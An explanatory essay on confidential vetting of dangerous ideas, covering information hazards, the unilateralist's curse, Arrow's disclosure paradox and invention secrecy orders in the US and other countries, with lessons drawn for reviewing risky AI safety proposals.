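# Confidential vetting of dangerous ideas: the record of invention secrecy and its lessons for AI safety proposals

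## What is a dangerous idea, and why have it vetted in private?

Confidential vetting means showing an idea to a few reviewers, who keep it to themselves, before anyone decides whether to publish it. Patent offices and defence agencies vet inventions this way, some scientific journals vet papers that could help someone make a biological weapon, and software companies vet reports of security flaws. The reviewers may clear the idea, ask for changes or try to stop it from spreading, and in some countries the law lets them order it kept secret.

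The main reason for vetting is that the person who has an idea is often badly placed to judge it. An engineer who has worked out a new method may suspect that it is valuable and also that it would help someone do harm. But the engineer may not know whether the method works, whether specialists tried it years ago, or what a hostile user could do with it. Other people know these things, but the engineer cannot ask them without revealing the method and so beginning to spread an idea that may be dangerous.

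People interested in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, now face this problem too. In the brief, undated forum post *Question from amatuer*, a newcomer asks where amateurs should submit solutions for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) that "should not be posted openly". States and scientific institutions have faced versions of that question for much longer, and their experience is the best available evidence on how well private vetting works.

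### Information hazards

The usual term for a dangerous idea, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011) defined it in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Because the term refers to a risk, an idea can be an information hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. A reviewer who restricted an idea that then did no harm was therefore not necessarily wrong.

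Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard exists even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already published. Someone who wants to do harm has a great many options to search through, and a discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search.

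Reviewers have a good remedy only for the first of these. They can cut the details from a paper, but this does little about an idea hazard, since the abstract may give away everything important. Restricting an attention hazard can make it worse. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is worth having, and cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is hard to say how often suppression backfires like this, because successful suppression leaves no cases to count. A reading guide from the charity incubator Nonlinear passes on the observation that writers on the subject reuse about ten core examples.

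The same guide suggests asking how many other people already have the information or soon will. If several groups are close to a result, keeping one of them quiet at most delays the result's disclosure. Independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds a secret result without access to it, therefore limits what any vetting scheme can achieve.

### High-risk AI safety proposals

A high-risk AI safety proposal is an idea meant to make AI safer that could do harm if tried, or whose details could speed up dangerous capabilities or help people misuse AI. For example, to learn whether an AI system could help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw that ability out of it, and a technique that does so reliably would also help an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest,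 but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

Other proposals are risky because they make systems more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this side effect "capabilities externalities" and gives the example of work on truthfulness, which can also make a model more accurate overall. The paper recommends that researchers report the gains in safety and capability together. This helps much less with an untested idea than with a finished experiment, because the idea's author would have to guess both gains.

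A proposal can also be dangerous to carry out. Suppose a researcher wants to study a harmful behaviour by training an AI system to show it. The researcher may learn a good deal from the experiment, but the system may do damage if it gets outside the test environment.

For now, researchers often decide for themselves whether a result is safe to publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents evidence that language models let people with little bioscience training match or exceed experts on computer-based biology tasks. The paper describes its result as a possible attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway, without operational detail, because they thought concealment would hide a changing risk from the people who have to govern it. Their reasoning is sensible, but they had an interest in publishing, and outside review exists largely to check such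 judgments.

### The patent bargain

States came to vet private inventions partly because inventors bring them to the state for patents. A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited term, to stop others from using an invention. In exchange, the inventor has to explain it to the public. The US Code requires a description "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person skilled in the field could make and use the invention.

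American courts take the requirement seriously. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the drug company Amgen had claimed an entire class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies. It had identified 26 of them by amino acid sequence and outlined two methods for finding more. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that the methods amounted to little more than research assignments and that the patents were invalid.

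An inventor therefore cannot hold back the working details and still have a sound patent, so the published patent for a hazardous invention is a set of usable instructions open to any reader in any country. A government office receives those instructions before the public does, which gives the state a chance to intervene. A secrecy order stops the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. This suspends the bargain, so the public learns nothing and the inventor gets no monopoly.

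### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard argument against letting each inventor or researcher decide alone whether to share a dangerous idea, even though most of them mean well. One of its cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. Rotblat at first vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

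The general problem arises when several people can each release the same idea and one release is enough. Each of them estimates, with some error, whether release would do more good than harm. If release would be harmful, the outcome depends on the person with the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the more optimistic that estimate tends to be. The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, having valued the item more highly than everyone else did.

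The model of Bostrom and colleagues fits in a few lines. Let *V* be the true value of releasing the idea, negative if release is harmful. Each of *N* holders sees *V* plus a random error, and releases the idea if the sum is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one holder releases the idea with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one of them does so is

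*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If a harmful idea has *V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single holder wrongly releases it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder releases it rises to about 50% with four holders, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards publishing.

One remedy is for each holder to release an idea only if its estimated value exceeds a safety margin. If ideas are as likely to be good as bad (the model draws their values from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1), the best margin is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. With a margin of 1, four holders release the harmful idea only about 9% of the time, but still release an idea of value +1 94% of the time. This supports the reply in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So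 Cursed* that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. But the right margin depends on how many others hold the idea, which someone keeping it secret seldom knows.

Another remedy is to pool judgments. If five holders vote and abide by the majority, the harmful idea gets out about 3% of the time, against 58% when each acts alone. This is the statistical case for a review panel, but it assumes that the panelists' errors are independent. Five experts with the same training and employer may make the same mistakes, which would make the panel much less effective.

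The panel's rules also make a large difference. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member can spoil an initiative. If five reviewers each have a veto, they will block an idea of value +1 about 58% of the time, because the lowest estimate decides the outcome. A scheme that lets any of several agencies stop publication is therefore likely to restrict too much, even if every reviewer is competent and fair.

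There is a historical objection to all this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it, and many people are glad he did. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* states the objection in its title. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also grant that more deference would make matters worse in a community that already leans against independent action. That concession matters for invention secrecy, since a defence agency has obvious reasons to lean towards caution.

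### Arrow's disclosure paradox

People have to share an idea to pool their judgments of it, and whether to share it may be what is in dispute. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar difficulty in markets in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". The seller must explain enough to make the sale, but may then have nothing left to sell.

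A reviewer faces the same paradox, with danger in place of value. They cannot judge how hazardous a method is without seeing it, and they cannot unlearn it afterwards. Property rights ease the problem for ordinary inventions, because an inventor with a patent can sue a buyer who copies the invention. They do little for dangerous ideas, because a court can award damages for a lost sale but cannot make people forget how to build a weapon. Starting with a vague outline does not always help either, since with an idea hazard the outline is the dangerous part.

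Arrow also wrote that buyers who cannot inspect information before buying it may judge it by the average past value of that class of information. Busy experts are likely to judge proposals from strangers the same way. If most such proposals have been worthless, ignoring all of them is a reasonable policy, but the rare important one then goes unread too. A vetting body that wants to catch it has to pay people to read many bad ideas.

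In Arrow's analysis, secrecy is wasteful even when it works. Passing information on costs very little, so it is most efficient to let everyone use it, and keeping it secret loses whatever others would have made of it. The information may also leak. Arrow noted that any productive use of information reveals some of it and that employees carry it from firm to firm.

### Three forms of vetting

Some vetting is compulsory by law. The US Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, for instance, requires the patent commissioner to keep an invention secret if the government has a property interest in it and the head of the interested agency thinks disclosure might harm national security. People can also submit work to a government voluntarily. American cryptographers sent papers to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, but remained free to publish them regardless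 of its reply. Finally, people can submit work voluntarily to a private body. After two studies in the early 2000s that some thought would aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and to seek outside advice. In AI, AIWI's *Third Opinion* service puts questions from worried insiders to independent experts.

Compulsory schemes have the clear advantage of binding optimists who would otherwise go ahead, but only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist problem among nations, in which the most permissive nation decides. Voluntary schemes can cross borders, but they reach only people who choose to submit their ideas, and those people are probably more careful to begin with.

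Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee approve each decision to withhold part of an AI safety study. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. They would write down who could misuse the material and how, choose one of four levels of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. A public log would record that the restriction exists, and anyone who contested it would get a second review by a committee with at least half new members. Navaie worries that without such a procedure an exception for hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity", and the design guards well against that. But the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so it would miss a dangerous paper whose author wrongly believes it is safe.

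### Four tests

Vetting can fail in four ways, each of which gives a test for comparing schemes. Reviewers can restrict a harmless idea, which is a false alarm, or let a dangerous one through, which is a missed danger. They can nearly always reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other, so a low count of either means little on its own. The third failure is a leak, in which a restricted idea gets out through the reviewers, the inventor or a spy. The fourth is independent rediscovery, which ends a secret as surely as a leak does, even though nobody breaks a rule.

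The fourth test is lost innovation. It covers follow-on work that was never done because the original result was secret, and inventors who gave up, moved to another field or stopped submitting their ideas.

The evidence on these tests is bound to be uneven. A missed danger becomes known only if someone exploits it, and a false alarm usually becomes known only after the secrecy ends. Lost innovation is even harder to measure, because that requires comparing what inventors did with what they would have done if nobody had stopped them.

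## How do states screen inventions and order them kept secret?

The United States checks every patent application for possible harm to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the US Code, sets out the rules. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does a quick first check and sends worrying applications to defence agencies, which decide what to keep secret.

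Suppose an engineer who has never worked for the government applies to patent a coating that makes small drones harder to detect by radar.

### Screening and referral

A patent application starts out confidential. Patent office employees may not reveal it, and the office normally publishes it only after 18 months, according to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of its examination manual.

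Screening protects the coating only if the engineer kept it secret before filing. US law lets inventors patent an invention they have already made public, if they file soon enough afterwards. Nestor (2026) argues in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. If the engineer described the coating at a conference in March and filed in December, the screening would come too late to keep it secret.

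Screeners compare each application with the Patent Security Category Review List, which describes the kinds of technology that defence agencies want to see. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects documents on government secrecy, obtained the 1971 edition through a freedom of information request. Nestor reports that it includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. The government has released a more recent edition with almost everything blacked out, and it classifies the current list, so the engineer cannot check whether the coating is covered. There is a case for hiding the list, since publishing it would show foreign governments which technologies worry the US military, but secrecy leaves inventors with almost no warning.

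The first check takes little more than two minutes per application, according to a court motion by two federal unions reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The unions said that 25 of the patent office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening. They were contesting an order that took away their bargaining rights on national security grounds, so they had a reason to make the work sound minor. But their figures are plausible, since screening 600,000 applications a year at two minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or 800 hours for each of the 25 examiners. In two minutes, an examiner can see that a coating is meant to hide drones from radar, but can't judge whether it works or whether other countries already have it.

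Under the US Code, the commissioner of patents refers a private application for review if publishing it "might" be detrimental to national security. A defence agency must then conclude that publication "would" be detrimental before it can have the invention kept secret. Applying the looser test first is a sensible way to save experts' time, but the experts never see a dangerous application that the first test misses.

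*Patent Security Reviews*, from the Defense Department's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), lists the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy among the reviewing agencies. The president can add others, and in 2003 added the Department of Homeland Security. Everyone who reads a referred application must sign and date an acknowledgment, which goes into the file. If the coating's details later leaked, investigators would at least have a list of official readers.

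Inventions made outside the United States are a large exception. Under the regulations in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, another part of the manual, the office does not show applications for them to defence agencies. If an engineer in Brazil invented the same coating and applied for a US patent, the agencies would not review it. This makes some sense, because the US government has little power over what the Brazilian engineer publishes at home. It also means that the screening is a much better control on American inventors than on dangerous technology.

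### What an order forbids

If even one agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The US Code does not define what counts as detrimental to national security, and the agency does not have to weigh the danger against the invention's benefits.

The order covers the invention itself, so the engineer cannot get around it by describing the coating in a journal article or a second patent application. Without permission, the engineer also cannot explain the coating to anyone who did not know about it before the order, including the engineer's own employees. According to the USPTO's manual, the order does not imply that the government wants to use the invention or thinks it valuable.

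The manual distinguishes three types of order:

- Type I covers military or space technology that the government wants to keep from unlawful export. It leaves the owner fairly free to use the information at home, and names foreign countries in which the owner may apply for patents.
- Type II covers classified information whose owner has a security agreement with the Department of Defense. The owner has to handle the application like any other classified document.
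- Type III covers everything else. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this.

The engineer has no security agreement, so they would get a type I or type III order. A type I order might still let them sell the coating to American manufacturers, while a strict type III order would bar them from even describing it to one.

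The engineer may have told people about the coating before the order arrived. The engineer must promptly tell any US citizen in the United States who knows about the coating about the order and the penalties. If the engineer told a foreigner, or anyone in a foreign country, they must not mention the order to that person and must instead report the disclosure to the patent office. The manual gives no reason, but news of the order might persuade a foreign recipient that the coating was worth copying.

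The application meanwhile continues through part of the normal process. The office deletes it from its electronic image system and keeps it on paper, as described in USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings*. Examiners with security clearances then decide in a secure location whether the coating is patentable. If it is, they issue a notice of this under USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, but the office grants no patent until the order ends. The engineer may therefore learn that the invention is patentable but still have no right to stop anyone from using it.

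If an inventor discloses an invention that is under a secrecy order, the patent office can treat the invention as abandoned. The inventor then loses the application and all claims against the government based on the invention. Someone who breaks an order can also face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to the patent attorney Hansen in *Your patent sucks* (2026).

### Renewal, appeal and compensation

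An order lasts for one year. The agency that requested it can renew it for another year if it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. During a war or national emergency, however, orders stay in force until the war or emergency ends and for some time afterwards. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, kept orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

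The engineer can ask the patent office to lift the order. But according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office forwards the petition for a decision to the defence agency whose judgment it challenges. If the agency refuses, the engineer has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks success is unlikely, partly because applicants may not know why the agency objected.

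The engineer's best argument may be that the order is futile. If someone has already published the same method, the engineer can send the agency a copy. The engineer could also remove the sensitive part of the application, as long as the rest still explains how to make and use the coating. This would help if the sensitive part were, say, a military example, but not if it were the coating's composition.

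The USPTO notice estimates that the office will receive only five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to permit disclosure or modify an order, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Many of the owners are government agencies or contractors, who may not object to secrecy. Others may have decided that a petition would be a waste of time. The number of petitions alone is not enough to tell which reason is more common.

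The engineer can also seek compensation for the damage caused by the order and for any government use of the coating. Under the US Code, the engineer can do this only after the office has found that it would grant a patent without the order. The engineer applies to the agency that caused the order. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the engineer can sue for the rest.

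Proving the damage is harder. Hansen points out that the owner of an invention that has never reached the market may have no evidence of what it would have earned, and the secrecy order may be what kept it off the market. In 1980, a congressional committee found that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real" (quoted in Nestor).

### The foreign filing licence

If an invention was made in the United States, the Act requires a licence to apply for a patent abroad within six months of the US filing. Without this rule, an inventor could file in another country before the agencies had finished reading the application, and a secrecy order would then achieve little. The US application counts as a request for the licence. Someone who files abroad without a required licence can lose their US patent rights, though the patent office can grant one retroactively for an honest mistake.

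Far more inventors deal with the licensing rules than with secrecy orders. In its notice, the USPTO expects 6,948 petitions a year for expedited licences from people with no corresponding US application, compared with five to have a secrecy order lifted.

The licence also puts some pressure on the agencies to finish their reviews quickly. According to a patent office FAQ reproduced by USPTO.report, applicants get an implicit licence after six months. The agencies try to finish by then, but often take longer because they have so many cases. If a review runs past six months and the government has not imposed an order, the office still will not publish the application, but the applicant can file abroad, even though the law is meant to keep inventions from foreign adversaries.

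### The wartime system

Congress first authorised secrecy orders in 1917, during the First World War, and revived them on 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how the second programme worked. At first, inventors who broke an order risked only their patent rights. A 1941 law added the prison term and fine that still apply, and prohibited Americans from filing patent applications abroad without consent. In 1942 Congress extended the programme for as long as the country was at war.

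The patent office had 65 examining divisions, each specialising in a subject and led by a primary examiner. These examiners forwarded anything they thought related to national defence to a special office. There it was read by technical staff from the War Department, the War Production Board, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and the Petroleum Administration for War. As soon as one agency recommended secrecy, the patent office issued an order and stopped examining the application. Inventors received a standard letter that offered no way to appeal.

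Lifting an order was much harder. When one agency wanted to lift an order, the office circulated the application again, and all three other agencies had to agree. This took two to six months. A 1945 account quoted by Gross describes a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave the order in effect. Gross identified 4,837 orders in the records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, of which only 311 are recorded there as rescinded.

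Any one of the four agencies could thus impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to end it, which made harmless inventions easier to restrict than to release. Suppose each agency wrongly objects to 5% of harmless inventions, and their mistakes are independent. At least one agency will object to about 19% of them. If each agency would independently agree to release a given harmless invention 80% of the time, all four would agree only about 41% of the time. The real agencies probably shared many of their mistakes, which would weaken the effect, and Gross finds evidence that administrators generally avoided orders without compelling reasons.

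Because the war had ended, the agencies agreed at a meeting on 30 August 1945 to lift all outstanding orders on 30 November except those that an agency specifically asked to keep. This reversed the default, under which an invention had stayed secret unless an agency acted to release it. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy. Victory was clearly the main reason for releasing so many inventions, but the new default let the agencies release them in three months instead of arguing over thousands of separate files.

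The 1951 Act made the system permanent. Nestor explains that Congress was somewhat rushed because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime powers and opened the remaining secret applications. The Act added the one-year term and the right of appeal. It also let the commissioner lift an order once the agencies that had caused it no longer objected, without asking the others. One agency's objection was still enough to impose an order.

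### How many orders are in force?

The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000. The wartime rate was about 200 times higher.

The number of orders in force has nonetheless grown, because agencies seldom rescind them. It stood at 5,792 at the end of fiscal 2018, the highest since 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The table gives later figures, which up to fiscal 2024 come from the patent office via the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The last column counts John Doe orders, which cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest, such as the engineer's coating.

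| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures for fiscal 2025, which ended in September of that year, are less certain because they come from unofficial sources. Hansen gives the number of orders in force and the number of John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that contains figures later than its own date, gives the numbers of new orders and rescissions. These figures are consistent with the official count for 2024, since 6,471 orders in force that year, plus 102 new orders, minus 30 rescissions, equals the 6,543 in force in 2025.

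In each year in the table, the agencies lifted fewer than 1% of the orders in force, and in fiscal 2021 they lifted none. Some inventions, such as parts of nuclear weapons, surely deserve lasting secrecy. But if officials looked at every file afresh each year, they would probably find more than a handful that had become obsolete. They seem to renew most orders without reconsidering whether secrecy is still needed.

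The number of new orders varies more from year to year. The jump to 356 in fiscal 2024 came largely from the Navy, which went from 55 to 168, and the Air Force, which went from 43 to 113. The official table gives no reason for the increase, but none of the 356 were John Doe orders, so it evidently reflects inventions by the government and its contractors rather than a crackdown on private inventors. Over the six years, private inventors received 94 of the 776 new orders, or about 12%.

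Many of the orders are also milder than the word "secrecy" suggests. Just over half of those imposed from fiscal 2020 to 2024 were type I, the export-control type. The total number of orders in force therefore overstates how much technology the government has hidden completely.

The total could have grown much faster if the government had extended secrecy orders to inventions important to the country's "economic security", an idea on which the patent office asked for comments in 2012. Almost any commercially valuable invention could have qualified, including many that pose no danger. As Gross recounts, companies and lobbying groups replied that the change would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the US patent system. The government did not adopt the idea.

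### Britain, Germany, Japan and China

Other countries have made different choices about who decides, how long secrecy lasts and who gets paid.

In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office restrict an application at once if it contains information of a kind the government has listed as sensitive. A minister then decides whether publication would do harm, and must reconsider within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. The Act also covers danger to "the safety of the public", so Britain can restrict an invention that has no military use but would help a poisoner, for example. Compensation is less generous, because if secrecy causes an applicant hardship, the minister may pay what seems reasonable, with the Treasury's consent, but does not have to.

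Germany sets a higher bar for secrecy orders. Under section 50 of its Patent Act, the patent office can order secrecy only for a state secret, which German criminal law defines as something that must stay hidden from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to the country's external security. The office consults the defence ministry before making an order and checks every year whether the grounds still hold. An inventor can challenge the order before the Federal Patent Court, whose judges had no part in making it. If no order arrives within four months of filing, an applicant who is unsure may normally assume that the invention is not secret.

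Germany also grants secret patents, which it enters in a special register. The inventor of a radar-defeating coating would have a patent that the public could not read. An inventor who gives up peaceful uses of the invention because of the secrecy order can claim compensation from the federal government, but only for losses they could not reasonably be expected to bear.

Japan abolished an earlier system of secret patents for military inventions in 1948. Its present system dates from May 2024, when the patent provisions of its 2022 Economic Security Promotion Act took effect. The Japan Patent Office first checks whether an application falls within one of 25 published fields of technology. It forwards matching applications to the Cabinet Office for full review, but in some fields with large civilian markets it does so only if there is also a link to defence or the state, such as government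 funding. The prime minister makes the final decision. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed.

The Japanese law requires the government to weigh the danger of disclosure against the harm that secrecy would do to industry, which US law does not. The government must also warn the applicant before imposing an order, and the applicant can then avoid the order by withdrawing the application. This spares inventors the surprise that an American engineer may get, but it also means that patent law does not restrict what an inventor who withdraws can do with a dangerous idea. Japan promises to compensate losses that would ordinarily result from an order.

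China has two routes to a secret patent. A separate defence patent office examines defence inventions, while the ordinary patent office handles other inventions that need secrecy for national security or other major state interests. Under China's 2004 defence patent regulations, a defence patent lasts 20 years, and the defence patent office can declassify it early or extend the secrecy after the patent ends. The regulations do not require a yearly decision to continue the secrecy. The state pays the owner of a defence patent when it issues the certificate, and if an employee made the invention, the employer must pass on at least half of the money. An owner can therefore be paid without proving a lost sale, although the defence patent office sets the amount.

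China also requires a secrecy review before anyone files abroad for a patent on an invention made in China, and refuses a Chinese patent to those who skip it. In Britain, residents need permission to file abroad before filing at home only if the application concerns military technology or could otherwise endanger national security or the public.

Of the five countries, Germany seems to have the best protection against unnecessary orders, because it both defines a threshold for them and allows appeals to a court. Japan publishes the list of fields it screens, so the United States could probably publish at least a general version of its own list, despite the American argument for keeping it classified.

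### Secrecy shared between allies

An inventor who obeys a secrecy order in one country can lose patent rights in another, even when the two countries are allies. Gross reports that during the Second World War, National Cash Register stood to lose its British patent rights unless it pursued an application that a US secrecy order barred it from pursuing.

Under a 1960 agreement on the secrecy of defence inventions, if one NATO member orders an invention kept secret and lets the owner apply for a patent in another, the second member must keep it secret too. Only the first country can end this arrangement, and it must give the others six weeks' notice before lifting its own order, so that they can object. The second country can require the inventor to give up any claim to compensation for the secrecy it imposes, so an inventor with orders in four countries may be able to seek payment in only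 one.

The United States also has separate agreements with many of these countries and with some outside NATO. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists one with Japan from 1956, eight years after Japan abolished its own secret patents. In all, USPTO's manual lists 18 countries that have reciprocal agreements with the United States. Nine of the US secrecy orders in fiscal 2024 were of foreign origin.

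Under these agreements, the second country accepts the first country's judgment that an invention should be secret, so a needless order in Washington can lead to needless orders in Paris and Oslo. The agreements do not cover an engineer outside the participating countries who has the same idea. The United States also has no reciprocal agreement with the European Patent Office, so the owner of a secret American invention has to apply to individual European countries, with the help of the agency that requested the order.

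## How often do the screeners pick the wrong ideas?

Nobody knows the overall error rate, because the files stay closed. A few mistakes became public, mostly because the inventors protested loudly. The best documented are three secrecy orders on civilian cryptography, two from 1978 and one from 1987.

Much of the evidence on the first two comes from *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. At its hearings, the committee questioned both the inventors and the officials who had restricted them.

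### Three orders on cryptography

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation that handled the university's patents applied to patent the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the National Security Agency (NSA) had requested. The order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

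Davida could hardly obey the order. He first learned of it in a telephone call, while students waiting to see him listened. His department may already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and the order required him to name the people he had sent it to. The university's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the research, and newspapers across the country covered the story. The patent office lifted the order in mid-June, after about eight weeks.

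Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the House committee that the order was a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that research had already passed, and that a "middle level employee" had been able to say no. He also said the NSA would not have sought an order if Davida had published in academic journals. This is an odd defence, since a journal article would probably have spread the design sooner than a patent. The NSA restricted Davida's device because the patent application happened to pass through an office where the agency could act.

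The second order arrived at about the same time. Carl Nicolai and his colleagues had invented a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. It replaced the usual regular radio wave with one that varied in a seemingly random pattern, so only a receiver running the same pattern in step could recover the speech. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors were applying an idea someone else had already described, and several companies were interested in the product. *Time* magazine put the scrambler's price at about $100, far less than its competitors. It also reported that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they declined.

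NSA staff disagreed about the scrambler. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes a declassified internal history of the episode. The research and communications security directorates opposed a secrecy order. One senior official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted an order, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

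The patent office lifted this order on 11 October 1978, after nearly six months. By then Nicolai had publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The inventors got their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that their publicity had helped sell the scrambler, because buyers could infer that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

Nicolai's case is less clear than Davida's. A cheap scrambler might well have made eavesdropping harder for the NSA. But if the technique was already public, silencing one group of inventors would have done little to stop other people from building scramblers.

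The third order covered a way to prove one's identity without giving away a password. Amos Fiat, Adi Shamir and Uriel Feige developed it at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, explains the method, which in a simplified form works as follows:

1. A smart card holds a secret number *s*. Everyone knows a large number *n*, the product of two primes that nobody knows, and the card's owner publishes the remainder when *s*² is divided by *n*. Working back from that remainder to *s* is as hard as finding the two primes.
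2. To prove its identity, the card picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*².
3. The machine checking the card asks at random for either *r* or *r* × *s*, and squares the answer to see whether it matches the published numbers.

A forger who does not know *s* can prepare for either request but not both, so fails each round half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The checking machine never obtains *s*, so a dishonest shopkeeper cannot copy the card.

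The inventors applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. Their application mentioned potential military uses, so the patent office sent it to all the defence agencies. At the Army's request, the office imposed a secrecy order on 6 January 1987, three days before the six-month review period ended. The inventors then had to account for everyone they had told about the invention.

Many people had already learned of the method. Shamir and his colleagues had lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a large international mathematics congress in Berkeley. The institute was also mailing copies to people who wrote in. Outerbridge (1987) reprinted the cover letter from one of these in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style*, and advised readers to request their own copy, saying it was sure to become a collector's item.

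Shamir asked the organisers of a conference in New York what to do about a paper they were due to publish. The organisers told colleagues, and some of them phoned the NSA, as did a *New York Times* reporter. Within two days, according to Landau, the patent office had rescinded the order, though Shamir did not hear officially for another six weeks. The order was in force for about three months at most. The official reason for lifting it was that the inventors were not American. Shamir credited the NSA with helping behind the scenes, but the agency would not comment.

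In all three cases, the reviewers' clearest mistake was to underestimate how much other people already knew. Defence Department spokesmen told Landau that the Army would not have asked for the third order if its evaluators had known that the work was foreign or already public. They could have learned both facts by asking the inventors, who had been lecturing on the work all summer. Checking this doesn't require the expertise needed to judge how dangerous an idea is.

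Landau is only partly right to conclude that researchers probably benefit from having several agencies review patents, because one may restrain another. A single agency's objection is enough for an order, so adding agencies can only produce more orders unless they consult one another first. The NSA's cryptologists knew about the Israeli work, but nobody told them about the order until it was in force.

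Publicity also did more for these inventors than the formal appeal. Between 1958 and 1980, the patent office sent three appeals to the Department of Commerce, and the agencies withdrew all three orders before the secretary ruled on them. The cryptographers had universities, colleagues and reporters to help them. An engineer working alone might have obeyed the order, and nobody would have heard about the mistake.

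### What the screeners look for

Screeners refer far more inventions than the agencies restrict. In fiscal 1979, the patent office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 to defence agencies. It issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried security markings. The agencies therefore restricted 43 of the roughly 4,600 unmarked applications they saw, or about 1%.

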